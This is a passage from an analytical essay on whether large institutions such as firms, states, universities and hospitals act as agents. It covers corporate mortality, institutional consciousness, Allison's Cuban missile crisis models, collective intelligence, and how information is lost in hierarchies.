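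Some of Levin's readers extend the idea to economies. They compare laws, business associations and patronage networks to the signals between cells, and draw on the economist Mushtaq Khan's explanation of industrial growth in South Korea. In the 1960s, South Korea and Pakistan both gave large companies export subsidies, cheap loans and protection from imports. Pakistani companies could keep their subsidies even if they performed badly, because they had political connections. Japanese colonial rule had broken up such networks in Korea, so the government could take support away from a company that missed its export target and give it to another. These readers compare the breakup of the networks to metamorphosis, in which an animal has to break down some old tissues before it can grow new ones.

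Khan explains the South Korean outcome by what companies could protect and what the government stood to gain, including larger kickbacks from companies that succeeded. This explanation doesn't require the economy to have had a goal. A tadpole's cells, by contrast, corrected a misplaced eye without any biologist specifying where it belonged. When an economy fails to industrialise, it has usually missed a standard that economists or politicians set for it. Extending the comparison to economies therefore seems to count too many things as agents. Levin's general answer to this kind of worry is that attributing goals to a system is an experimental hypothesis, which people should keep only if it helps them predict or change what the system does. The hypothesis meets that test well for the heat-pump firm but rather badly for a national economy.

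Even where an institution clearly has goals, their size can be misleading, because its members may have goals just as large. Finland has built a repository that should isolate spent nuclear fuel for about 100,000 years, far longer than any animal plans for, but the engineers who designed it can have the same goal. A clerk can also think about her ministry as a whole, judge its plans and decide to oppose them, whereas a skin cell presumably cannot represent the hand it is part of. Levin's scale works best for comparing a whole with its parts when the parts have much smaller goals, which is often not the case in institutions.

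### How long companies last

Many animals become frail with age, but Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. Their study, *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), used records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. In every business sector, the half-life, or the time by which half of a group of companies had disappeared, was about a decade.

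A constant risk produces a simple survival curve. If *h* is the yearly rate of disappearance, the share of companies left after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*),

and a half-life of ten years gives *h* = ln 2 / 10, or about 0.07. A company therefore has roughly a 93 per cent chance of lasting another year, whether it has already lasted five years or fifty. Of 1,000 companies, about 500 would remain after ten years, 250 after twenty, and one after a century. Human mortality is very different, since an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years.

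This result does not quite rule out ageing in companies. If weak companies disappear early and only strong ones grow old, each company's risk of disappearing could rise over time while the average stayed flat. Even if companies do not age, that would not set them apart from all living things, because hydra, a small freshwater animal, hardly seems to age in the laboratory. The sample also includes only public companies, so it provides little evidence about family shops, charities or ministries.

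A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a death. Far more of these companies disappeared through mergers and acquisitions than through bankruptcy or liquidation. After an acquisition, the factories may keep running and the staff may keep their jobs, whereas a zebra's organs stop working when a lion eats it. The company's owners may also have wanted the sale because it made them rich. The origin of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, is a closer comparison. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that entered another cell and went on working inside it. Biologists treat this as the beginning of a new kind of organism.

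A company's business can also survive after legal records show that the company has ended. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and a new company bought most of its business and went on making cars. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, survival depends on whether the network of mutually dependent processes continues, and General Motors' network largely did. The ten-year half-life therefore measures how long companies typically remain separate and publicly traded, but the activities they organise may last much longer.

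### The case for a conscious United States

Most people think that a rabbit has conscious experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing a fox, and that a bowl of soup has none. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who think experience depends entirely on how matter is organised, should probably conclude that the United States has conscious experiences too.

Schwitzgebel begins with two imaginary species. A supersquid's brain is spread across a thousand tentacles, which it can detach and send across the sea. The tentacles use light signals to keep thinking as one. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. An anthead can appreciate Shakespeare, although none of its insects has heard of him. He thinks a materialist who met such creatures and found them as good as we are at conversation and philosophy should accept that they were conscious.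 If he is right, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals.

He then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and each eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Most of what people see is the result of human activity. If even 1/300 of this visual stimulation counts as communication between people, the total is

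(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) / 300 = 10¹⁴.

The fraction is only a guess, and looking at a wall someone painted years ago may not count as receiving information from the painter. But Schwitzgebel accepts that a huge download would not be conscious, so he doesn't rely on the quantity of information alone. He also argues that the United States uses its information to pursue goals and monitor itself. For example, its army goes around mountains and its census counts its people. He thinks it responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal does.

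One objection is that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated this for pain, partly to rule out a swarm of bees feeling pain as a single being. Ned Block replied that, on this view, you would stop being conscious if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even though you would behave exactly as before. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, a different objection, that the abilities of the United States may come mostly from its people's own abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answers that much of a rabbit's vision may likewise happen within specialised parts of its brain, which then pass their results on.

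In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer offered materialists another principle for avoiding the conclusion. Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle was ad hoc and might not even exclude all existing groups. He says his own argument may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust any theory of mind that claims to cover every possible being. The last two seem more plausible, since the argument relies heavily on judgements about hypothetical creatures.

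### List's reply

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) agrees that states are agents but thinks they probably have little or no conscious experience. He relies on Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is more conscious the more its parts work as a whole. The theory measures this integration with a quantity called Φ (phi).

To calculate the simplified version of Φ that List uses, one divides the system into two parts, A and B. With A's present state fixed and B's varying at random, one measures in bits how uncertain A's next state is. The average of this uncertainty over A's possible present states is EI(B→A). EI(A→B) is calculated the same way with the parts swapped, and the two are added. Φ is this sum for the division that makes it smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

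Suppose two clerks each put out a red or a green flag every morning. If each clerk switches her flag's colour every day, neither flag depends on the other, and Φ is 0. If each clerk copies the other's colour from the day before, randomising one clerk's flag makes the other's next flag uncertain by one bit, so Φ is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

Some evidence supports the theory. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain of someone who is awake, the cortex responds with a complex pattern across many regions. In deep sleep or under anaesthetic, the response stays local or becomes uniform. The theory also explains why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but is less integrated, seems to contribute nothing to experience.

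List gives three reasons to think that Φ is low in organisations. Large organisations consist of units that depend much more on their own members than on one another. Individual brains do most of the thinking. And if part of a board began behaving at random, the other directors would still function in a fairly orderly way. The last reason is the weakest, because directors who adjust to their colleagues' erratic behaviour depend on them, which raises Φ. All three are estimates, since Φ is extremely difficult to calculate for anything as complicated as a company. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could, in principle, have the kind of integration that consciousness may require.

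Tononi's theory has a further rule that would exclude group consciousness even if a group's Φ were fairly high. When one integrated system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, and a person's brain presumably has a higher Φ than her employer. Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, could then become more integrated than any voter's brain, so that one more postal vote could make every voter unconscious without changing anyone's behaviour. List does not rely on this rule in his main argument, but he does rely on the claim that rich experience requires a high Φ. Global workspace theory instead links consciousness to a central exchange that shares information across a system. List accepts that an organisation could have such an exchange, but he doubts that the theory explains experience at all.

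### Why agency does not depend on the answer

List separates experience from awareness, which means having information and being able to use it. A university can be aware of a scandal if it has a report on it, discusses it and changes its rules. It can even go to sleep in this sense, when its offices close for the holidays and it responds only to emergencies. None of this requires the university to feel anything. In a study that List cites, participants were much more willing to attribute intentions to groups than feelings, although later research suggests that this intuition varies between cultures.

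The functional test does not depend on whether an institution has experiences. If scientists proved that companies have none, the heat-pump firm would still prepare for the end of its subsidy. That discovery would not support Velasquez's premise about consciousness, so he would have to defend it separately.

Schwitzgebel also argues from agency to experience. Part of his evidence that the United States is conscious is that it pursues goals and responds to threats, so he could not require proof of consciousness before accepting that it has goals. He does not need to show that the country is anything over and above its people. Many philosophers think a person's experiences are nothing more than states of her brain but still accept that she has them, and he thinks the same could be true of a country and its citizens.

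Whether institutions are conscious matters more for what people might owe them, since List would grant rights of their own only to beings capable of experience. He considers Block's thought experiment in which an enormous population simulates a brain, each person acting as one neuron. Such a group might conceivably be conscious, but List thinks no existing company remotely resembles it.

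## How consistently large institutions pursue their goals

The heat-pump firm easily passed the tests for agency because the example gave it one clear goal and no internal disagreements. Real institutions are less consistent. They can still pass the tests, but they need some consistency. If a ministry's aims changed depending on who attended each meeting, an observer would predict its decisions better by studying those people than by attributing goals to the ministry.

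### Three explanations of the missiles in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites in October, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Two weeks after the photographs were taken, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) used the crisis to compare three ways of explaining what a government does.

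The rational model is the most familiar. It treats the government as a single actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would lead to. To explain an act, an analyst looks for a goal that would make it a reasonable choice. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union, did this for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They rejected the idea that the Soviets only wanted to probe American intentions, because the Soviets were installing not only medium-range missiles but also intermediate-range ones, which cost more and were easier to spot.

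Other details are harder to fit to any single goal. The Soviets took great care to hide the missiles on the voyage to Cuba and unloaded them at night. But they built the launch sites in the open, in a layout that American analysts recognised from the Soviet Union, and made little effort to camouflage them until Kennedy had announced their discovery. Neither a desire for secrecy nor indifference to it explains both the care taken at sea and the exposed sites.

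The organisational model explains an act as the combined output of several large organisations, each following its own routines. On this view, the people in charge of shipping were used to secrecy, while the missile crews built the sites as they always had at home, without camouflage. This explanation is plausible, but Western analysts at the time had no Soviet records to check it against.

In the bargaining model, an act results from a contest among officials with different jobs, goals and amounts of power. This fits the American side of the crisis well. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites, his defence secretary argued for a blockade, and several advisers changed their minds during days of debate. An analyst using the rational model can explain the blockade as a sensible middle course between doing nothing and attacking, but could have justified an air strike almost as easily.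 To explain why one option won, the analyst has to know who argued for it and whom the president trusted.

Allison illustrates the differences with a game of chess that an observer follows on a screen. At first the observer would assume that one player was moving the pieces to win. After several games, the observer might suspect instead that a loose alliance of organisations was playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or the observer might suspect that several players were bargaining over each move, and that one of them had let a knight go because the loss made his own rook more important.

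However, an institution's inconsistent behavior can result from one leader changing his mind as well as from a struggle among several people. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second message the next day added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hard-liners had overruled Khrushchev. Historians who later worked in Soviet archives found that both messages were his, and that he had demanded more because he had come to think an American attack was less likely.

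Allison calls the rational model a productive shorthand but thinks analysts must at least supplement it. He also points out that the model best suits decisions made by a few people facing a threat to the whole nation. If it leaves gaps even in such cases, it probably leaves larger ones in farm policy or hospital funding, where more organisations are involved and no senior leader follows events every day.

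*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis. The models are safer to use as sets of questions to ask about a decision than as tested theories.

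Routines alone do not rule out the Soviet state's being an agent, since they can help an institution pursue its goals, as they help a fire brigade put out fires. They count against agency when they defeat the institution's goal and nobody corrects them. The Soviet missile crews did eventually cover their equipment, so the state could adapt, but they did so only after secrecy had stopped mattering. An observer who attributed goals to the Soviet Union would have predicted its broad conduct fairly well, but would have done badly at predicting how it built the launch sites.

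### Decisions without stable goals

In each of Allison's models, a nation, an organisation or an official has goals. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) considered institutions where nobody is sure what the goals are. They called these institutions "organised anarchies". Their preferences are vague and inconsistent, their members do not understand how they work, and whoever happens to have time takes part in decisions. The paper's main example is the university.

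In such an institution, people often have solutions before they have problems. For instance, someone may want the university to buy a computer, and then look for a task that would justify it. Each occasion for a decision resembles a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The subject of the decision depends on which other occasions are available and who is around to contribute.

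Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten people, ten decisions, twenty problems and twenty rounds. In each round, every person works on whichever decision open to them seems closest to completion, and the simulation assigns every unsolved problem to a decision by a similar rule. The group makes a decision once people have put in enough effort to deal with all the problems assigned to it.

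In one version, each problem needs 2.2 units of effort, and the ten people together supply 3.3 useful units per round. A decision with three problems attached needs 6.6 units, or two rounds of everyone's work. But if all three problems move to another decision, the first one no longer needs any effort, and the group makes it at once without solving any of them. Cohen and colleagues call this decision by flight. In a decision by oversight, people act quickly before any problem has become attached. The third kind, decision by resolution, is the only one that solves problems.

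Across 324 simulations, the groups made an average of nine decisions in ten but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only about 40 per cent of decisions solved any problems. Lack of effort alone cannot explain this, because people had just enough energy to solve every problem in the most demanding version, and three times as much as they needed in the easiest. Important decisions were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems. In the versions with a hierarchy, people made 86 per cent of the important decisions that came up early without solving any problems (by flight or oversight), compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant early ones.

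These figures come from a computer simulation rather than a sample of universities, and the simulation assumes that people do not rank problems by importance unless the organization's structure does it for them. It shows that a group can be busy and make nearly all its decisions without any goal guiding them. An outsider who read only the minutes of such a group might well infer a strategy that no member had.

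Cohen and colleagues say that every organisation is partly like this, some of the time. Agency may therefore vary between an institution's activities. A university may pay its staff on time every month and defend its budget against every threat, yet have no settled view about what it should teach. Under the functional test, it would count as an agent when it defends its budget, but there might be no identifiable goal behind its latest curriculum reform.

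### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

How steadily a group keeps to its goals is separate from how well it can pursue a goal it is given. Psychologists have studied that ability in small teams, starting from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers summarise this tendency with a single statistical factor called general intelligence.

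In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups have a general intelligence factor like the one found in individuals. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. The second study used 152 groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

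These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because one factor would account for 20 per cent even if the five tasks were unrelated. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, that factor's share is (1 + 4*r*)/5, so 43 per cent corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29.

The factor was only weakly correlated with the members' intelligence, at 0.15 for their average and 0.19 for the cleverest member. In the first study, its correlation with how well the groups later played checkers against a computer was 0.52. Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

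Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested these claims in three studies with 312 people and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in intelligence between groups, and that equal turn-taking made no detectable difference.

The largest analysis since then supports Woolley's side. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variation on average. How members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill, then the make-up of the group. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from the same research team. The analysis also left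 out published studies by other researchers, most of which conflict with its finding.

That omission matters because results have depended so much on who ran the study. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The factor's average correlation with performance on later tasks was 0.26, which means it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation for members' average intelligence was even lower, at 0.06, but that figure came from only five samples, and three older reviews had found a correlation of about 0.28.

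Recent work also suggests that one factor is too simple. When Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed 22 studies with the same totals of people and groups, and found strong support for a hierarchy with three factors for memory, attention and reasoning. Groups probably do differ in how well they work together, but it is unsettled whether they have a general ability distinct from their members' intelligence.

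Applying these findings to large institutions requires inference, because nearly all the groups had between two and six members, who typically spent an hour or two on tasks the experimenters had chosen. Some of the findings cannot apply directly. If each person in a ministry of 40,000 spoke for one minute, the meeting would last almost 28 days without a break. Because the experimenters supplied the goals, the results also don't show whether an institution can keep to goals of its own.

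### What size adds and what it costs

Evidence about larger groups is mostly indirect, but AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives several good reasons to expect size to increase what an institution can do. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Specialists can together make things that none of them could make alone, and even a pencil requires more skills than one person is likely to learn. Members can also catch one another's mistakes. In a 1932 experiment, most of the suggestions that groups of four rejected on the hardest problems were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

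Averaging many people's judgments also reduces error. If 100 people guess the weight of an object, and each is typically wrong by 10 kilograms, independently of the others, the average of their guesses will typically be wrong by 10/√100, or 1 kilogram. But averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares, and colleagues who read the same reports share many errors. Some other benefits of size level off quickly. In a 1952 study, groups beat individuals at a game like Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

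Coordination becomes much harder as an institution grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, while forty thousand form about 800 million. A large institution therefore has to divide its work among departments, whose members deal mainly with one another. This division can make decisions more effective. In the garbage-can simulations, 58 per cent of decisions solved problems when each problem could go to only one decision, compared with 26 per cent when any problem could go to any decision. But problems waited longer for a decision they could go to, and most decisions took longer.

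Departments also develop their own routines and goals, as the Soviet missile crews seem to have done, and they lose information when they pass it up the hierarchy. As institutions get larger, they therefore tend to become able to do more but harder to direct towards one purpose. The strength of this tendency is uncertain, because institutions that differ in size usually differ in many other ways.

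### Whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

Some writers think large corporations already show what it would be like to live with a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that runs a factory, is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and takes over the world's resources to do so. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that corporations are paperclip maximisers with profit in place of paperclips. He calls them "slow AIs", a term he takes from the novelist Charlie Stross.

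One of O'Reilly's examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they planned to give doctors. People were in charge throughout, but he thinks human control offers little protection because companies pay executives and directors in stock options, so the people who are supposed to restrain the pursuit of profit also gain from it.

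Corporations outperform individuals at many things, such as designing and building airliners, which nobody could do alone. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article argues that they are still far from superintelligent. When a strong chess program makes a move that looks like a mistake, an ordinary player should assume that the move is good for a reason the player has missed. The commenter calls a system instrumentally efficient if the same is true of everything it does, so that no human can find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it has chosen. Corporations are nothing like this, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had known for years to be a mistake.

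A reply to the comment says that efficiency is relative, since a corporation might be inefficient compared with a market but still too capable for the people trying to control it. It adds that past attempts to constrain such institutions could be instructive. That seems right, and the comment's standard is far stricter than any test of agency.

The comparison with a single-minded maximiser is weaker. Some companies keep a bad chief executive for years, or let the sales department give away profit in discounts to meet a volume target, and a maximiser would do neither. Allison's questions apply to firms as well as governments, and much of what a firm does may come from routines or from bargains between departments. Purdue is also an awkward example because members of one family, the Sacklers, owned it. The pursuit of profit may simply have been theirs, as in the company whose founder decides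 everything. If pay explains why executives fail to restrain a company, an individualist can accept that explanation without supposing that the company wants anything.

A firm can do steady harm without being coherent. Bonuses, promotions and the threat of bankruptcy push many departments in the same direction, so their mistakes add up, whereas unrelated mistakes would help the public in some cases and hurt it in others. A tobacco company could be muddled about its overseas expansion and its computer systems while every department that dealt with health research found some reason to play down the risks of smoking.

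O'Reilly's remedy is to give both corporations and AI systems several goals, with profit as a constraint. He compares money to petrol, which a car needs for a road trip but which isn't the purpose of the trip. Large firms already have several goals, though, and often no agreed way of ranking them. Adding another would change little unless the firm also decided which goal gives way when two conflict, and who can make the sales department comply.

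## Why large institutions are hard for their members to understand

Someone who wanted to make the sales department comply would have to find out who sets its targets, why they chose volume over profit, and what might change their minds. In a large firm, even longtime employees may not know.

Scott studied the opposite problem, how a state comes to know its people. In one of his examples, forestry officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue a forest could bring in each year, so they treated it as a volume of saleable wood. Their figures left out the leaves that people fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicines and tanning, and the land where their animals grazed. Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps, which include only what interests the official observer.

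Members have abridged maps of their institutions too, such as an organisation chart, an annual report or what a colleague said over lunch. A state can change society to fit its map, but a nurse who misunderstands her hospital cannot reorganise it to match her idea of it. For example, once a land register has the force of law, the person it lists as the owner becomes the owner, regardless of village custom. Scott also describes the modern beehive, whose standard frames let a beekeeper inspect the colony and take honey without destroying it, but don't help the bees understand the beekeeper.

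### Four things a member might know

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 staff introduces a rule that patients who are well enough to go home must leave their beds by 11 a.m. A nurse might know the structure behind the rule, for example that an operations committee made it and the medical director can overrule the committee. She might know the reason for the rule, to free beds for emergency patients. She might know its effects, including whether emergency patients wait less and whether more discharged patients come back within a week. She might also know what would change it. A complaint from the doctors might be enough, or the rule might stay as long as the health ministry judges hospitals by their waiting times.

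Structure is usually the easiest of these to learn, because the hospital can print an organisation chart. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) distinguished state descriptions, such as blueprints, from process descriptions, such as recipes. The chart is a blueprint, but a nurse who wants to know how to get the rule repealed needs something more like a recipe, including whom to approach, in what order and with what evidence. The chart is also an incomplete blueprint, since Simon remarked that the formal hierarchy exists only on paper and that real organisations contain many other relationships.

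### Knowledge spread among many people

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge never exists in one place. Much of it is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or who has spare stock. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision.

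The hospital has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The nurse knows that the man in bed six cannot leave until his daughter finishes work at two. The pharmacist knows that take-home medicines are rarely ready before noon. The committee sees only a figure for occupied beds, which counts both delays in the same way. But the nurse cannot see the ambulances queuing outside, so she cannot judge the rule as a whole any better than the committee can.

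Hayek thought that prices solve this problem in a market. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people use less tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. Most large institutions rely more on instructions than on internal prices, so the comparison is only partial, but the example shows that people can coordinate well without understanding what they are part of. That coordination doesn't help someone who wants to know why the hospital adopted a rule or how to change it.

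Staff can learn from one another, but in a large institution nobody has time to talk to everyone. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 50 million for the hospital's 10,000 staff. Most of these pairs never need to speak, but even ten minutes with each of her 9,999 colleagues would take the nurse about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year. By the end, much of what she had heard at the start would be out of date.

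Institutions handle problems too large for any one person by splitting them into smaller ones and sending each role the information for its own part. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) traces this division of work to what James March and Simon called bounded rationality, the limits on anyone's attention, memory and ability to calculate. The hospital could not function without this division, but it also keeps the nurse from seeing most of what the hospital does.

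### What gets lost between levels

In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy. The last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that something similar happens to information and instructions in a hierarchy. He let α stand for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every level, the fraction that survives from the top of an organisation with *n* levels to the bottom is

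α^(*n* − 1).

Information that travels the full length of a seven-level hierarchy is handed over six times. If each handover preserves 90 per cent of it, about 53 per cent survives, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If every manager has five subordinates, six handovers connect the chief executive to 5⁶ = 15,625 people at the bottom.

A flatter hierarchy doesn't necessarily help. If every manager had ten subordinates, information could reach 10,000 people in four handovers, and if each handover preserved 90 per cent of it, 66 per cent would survive all four. But managers would have less time for each subordinate. If this lowered the share preserved at each handover to 85 per cent, only 52 per cent would survive.

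Williamson used the model to explain why firms do not keep growing. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* quotes a review of the disadvantages he saw in size, including employees' difficulty in understanding what the company's activities are for and how their own work contributes. In the hospital, the nurse may hear "out by eleven" but not the reason for it, and the committee may be told that the wards are following the rule without learning of the exceptions. The damage can also build up, because a committee that misunderstands the wards will ask them the wrong questions.

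The model probably exaggerates the loss of simple messages because it assumes that nobody corrects errors. In practice, a nurse can look up the original memo, and a chief executive can email everyone at once. People also repeat a time or a target more accurately than an explanation. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated hierarchies with three to eleven levels to examine several remedies, including mentoring and a second hierarchy alongside the first. If two separate chains each had a 53 per cent chance of delivering a piece of information, the chance that at least one delivered it would be 78 per cent. This assumes that the chains fail independently, but two chains that start from the same ward report would share its mistakes.

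The example so far assumes that everyone is honest, but a ward manager whose promotion depends on her superiors has a reason to say that their rule is working. Suppose the wards have 100 serious problems with the rule, and each of six managers in the chain leaves out a tenth of those he hears about. The committee will hear of about 53. The arithmetic is the same as before, but these errors are harder to correct. Comparing reports from many wards would cancel out some accidental errors, but managers who want to please their superiors all err in the same direction. The committee could assume that every report is too favourable, but then honest managers would look worse than they are and would have a reason to start exaggerating too.

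Williamson took up the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". If so, leading an organisation does not guarantee understanding it. The chief executive may know more than the nurse about why the rule exists but less about its effects.

### Routines that nobody can explain

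Much of an institution's knowledge is in its routines. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, include in this term rules, procedures, conventions and technologies that can survive considerable staff turnover. They point out that routines preserve the lessons of experience but not the experience itself. A new nurse learns to check a certain drug twice, but if she never hears about the accident that led to the second check, she cannot tell whether the danger still exists.

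Some routines are hard to put into words. *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people developed interlocking routines for a shared task. Their behaviour suggested that each person stored their own part in procedural memory, the largely automatic memory used for skills such as riding a bicycle. People in such a routine may be unable to describe their own part, and nobody knows the whole routine.

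The US government ran into problems when it tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the problems cost $69 million to address, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO blamed lost knowledge, because the agency responsible had kept few records of how it made the material. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency replied that such difficulties are normal when starting to make a complex material, and that the retirement of experienced staff had added to them.

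According to a Los Alamos journal article cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the agency had to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, from historical records. The reconstructed process did not work properly at first. Investigators eventually found that modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity that the material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew would not have solved the problem.

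### Mistaken lessons

Members also misjudge the effects of a change because they usually can't see what would have happened without it. If the hospital introduces its rule just before an unusually mild winter, waiting times will fall, and many staff will credit the rule. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned something but have misunderstood how actions and results are connected. They note that almost any routine seems to succeed in very good times and none seems to in very bad times.

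Seniority can make this worse, because a company that promotes managers for good results will promote some who were lucky, and they will overestimate how well they can control risks. Members' interests also affect how they explain failure. When a policy fails, its supporters tend to conclude that people did not pursue it vigorously enough, while its opponents conclude that it was wrong. Two members can therefore have all the same figures and still disagree about what the institution has achieved.

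Members of an institution can accurately compare how well two procedures work now and still choose the worse one. Suppose a ward has used one discharge procedure for ten years and tries a better one for a week. The staff will probably be slower with the new procedure because they have had so little practice, and they may go back to the old one even though the new one would work better after a year. Levitt and March call this a competency trap.

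### How members manage without understanding everything

These obstacles would be overwhelming if every part of an institution depended equally on every other part. Simon thought complex systems are rarely like this. He imagined a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. In his numerical example, heat flows 50 to 100 times as fast between neighbouring cubicles in the same room as between neighbouring cubicles separated by a wall. The rooms take days to reach the same temperature, but the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature after a few hours. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

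Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. He thought departmental boundaries work much like the walls, because people deal mostly with a small number of colleagues.

Members have far less to keep track of when they can treat groups as single units. Suppose the hospital has 25 departments, each with 20 teams of 20 people. To follow every individual, the nurse would have to track 9,999 people. If she can treat other teams and departments as units, she only has to track 19 teammates, the 19 other teams in her department and the 24 other departments, a total of 62 people and groups. She doesn't need to know how the pharmacy works if she knows that it usually takes four hours to fill an order.

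Repetition also makes large institutions easier to understand. Simon showed that a grid of 64 letters could be described with 35 symbols because the same blocks of letters recurred. Similarly, institutions reuse standard roles and written rules, so a nurse who knows one ward already knows much about the next, including what its manager does and how to report an accident.

Simon also explained why such structures are common. He described two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts and combines them, while the other has to start again whenever an interruption makes his unfinished watch fall apart. Simon estimated that if there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the second watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. A hospital made up of fairly self-contained wards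 can likewise replace the staff of one ward without rebuilding the others.

How far this reassures members depends on how weak the links between departments are. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across a hierarchy can have effects that are hard to predict. *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of trade unions and business lobbies, which influence governments without being parts of them and are also active elsewhere. Simon himself made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. In a hospital, the computer system may be a similar exception, because if it fails, the nurse may need to know how the pharmacy works.

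Near-decomposability also helps more with daily work than with reform. The nurse can understand her ward this week while ignoring most of the hospital. But over several years, her ward's staffing depends on the budget, which depends on all the other departments. Changing the eleven o'clock rule may therefore depend on the slow connections that she can safely ignore from day to day.

### What uniform records cost

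An obvious remedy is to record more information in a standard form. The hospital could require nurses to explain every late discharge with one of eight codes. Staff on any ward could then compare their delays with those on other wards, and the committee would learn how often medicines arrive late.

The codes would take time to fill in, and they would leave out some of what nurses know. "Family reasons" could mean a daughter at work or a daughter who refuses to take her father home. If the hospital began to judge wards by the codes, nurses would have a reason to choose whichever code looked best. The new records might also help managers understand nurses much better without helping nurses understand managers.

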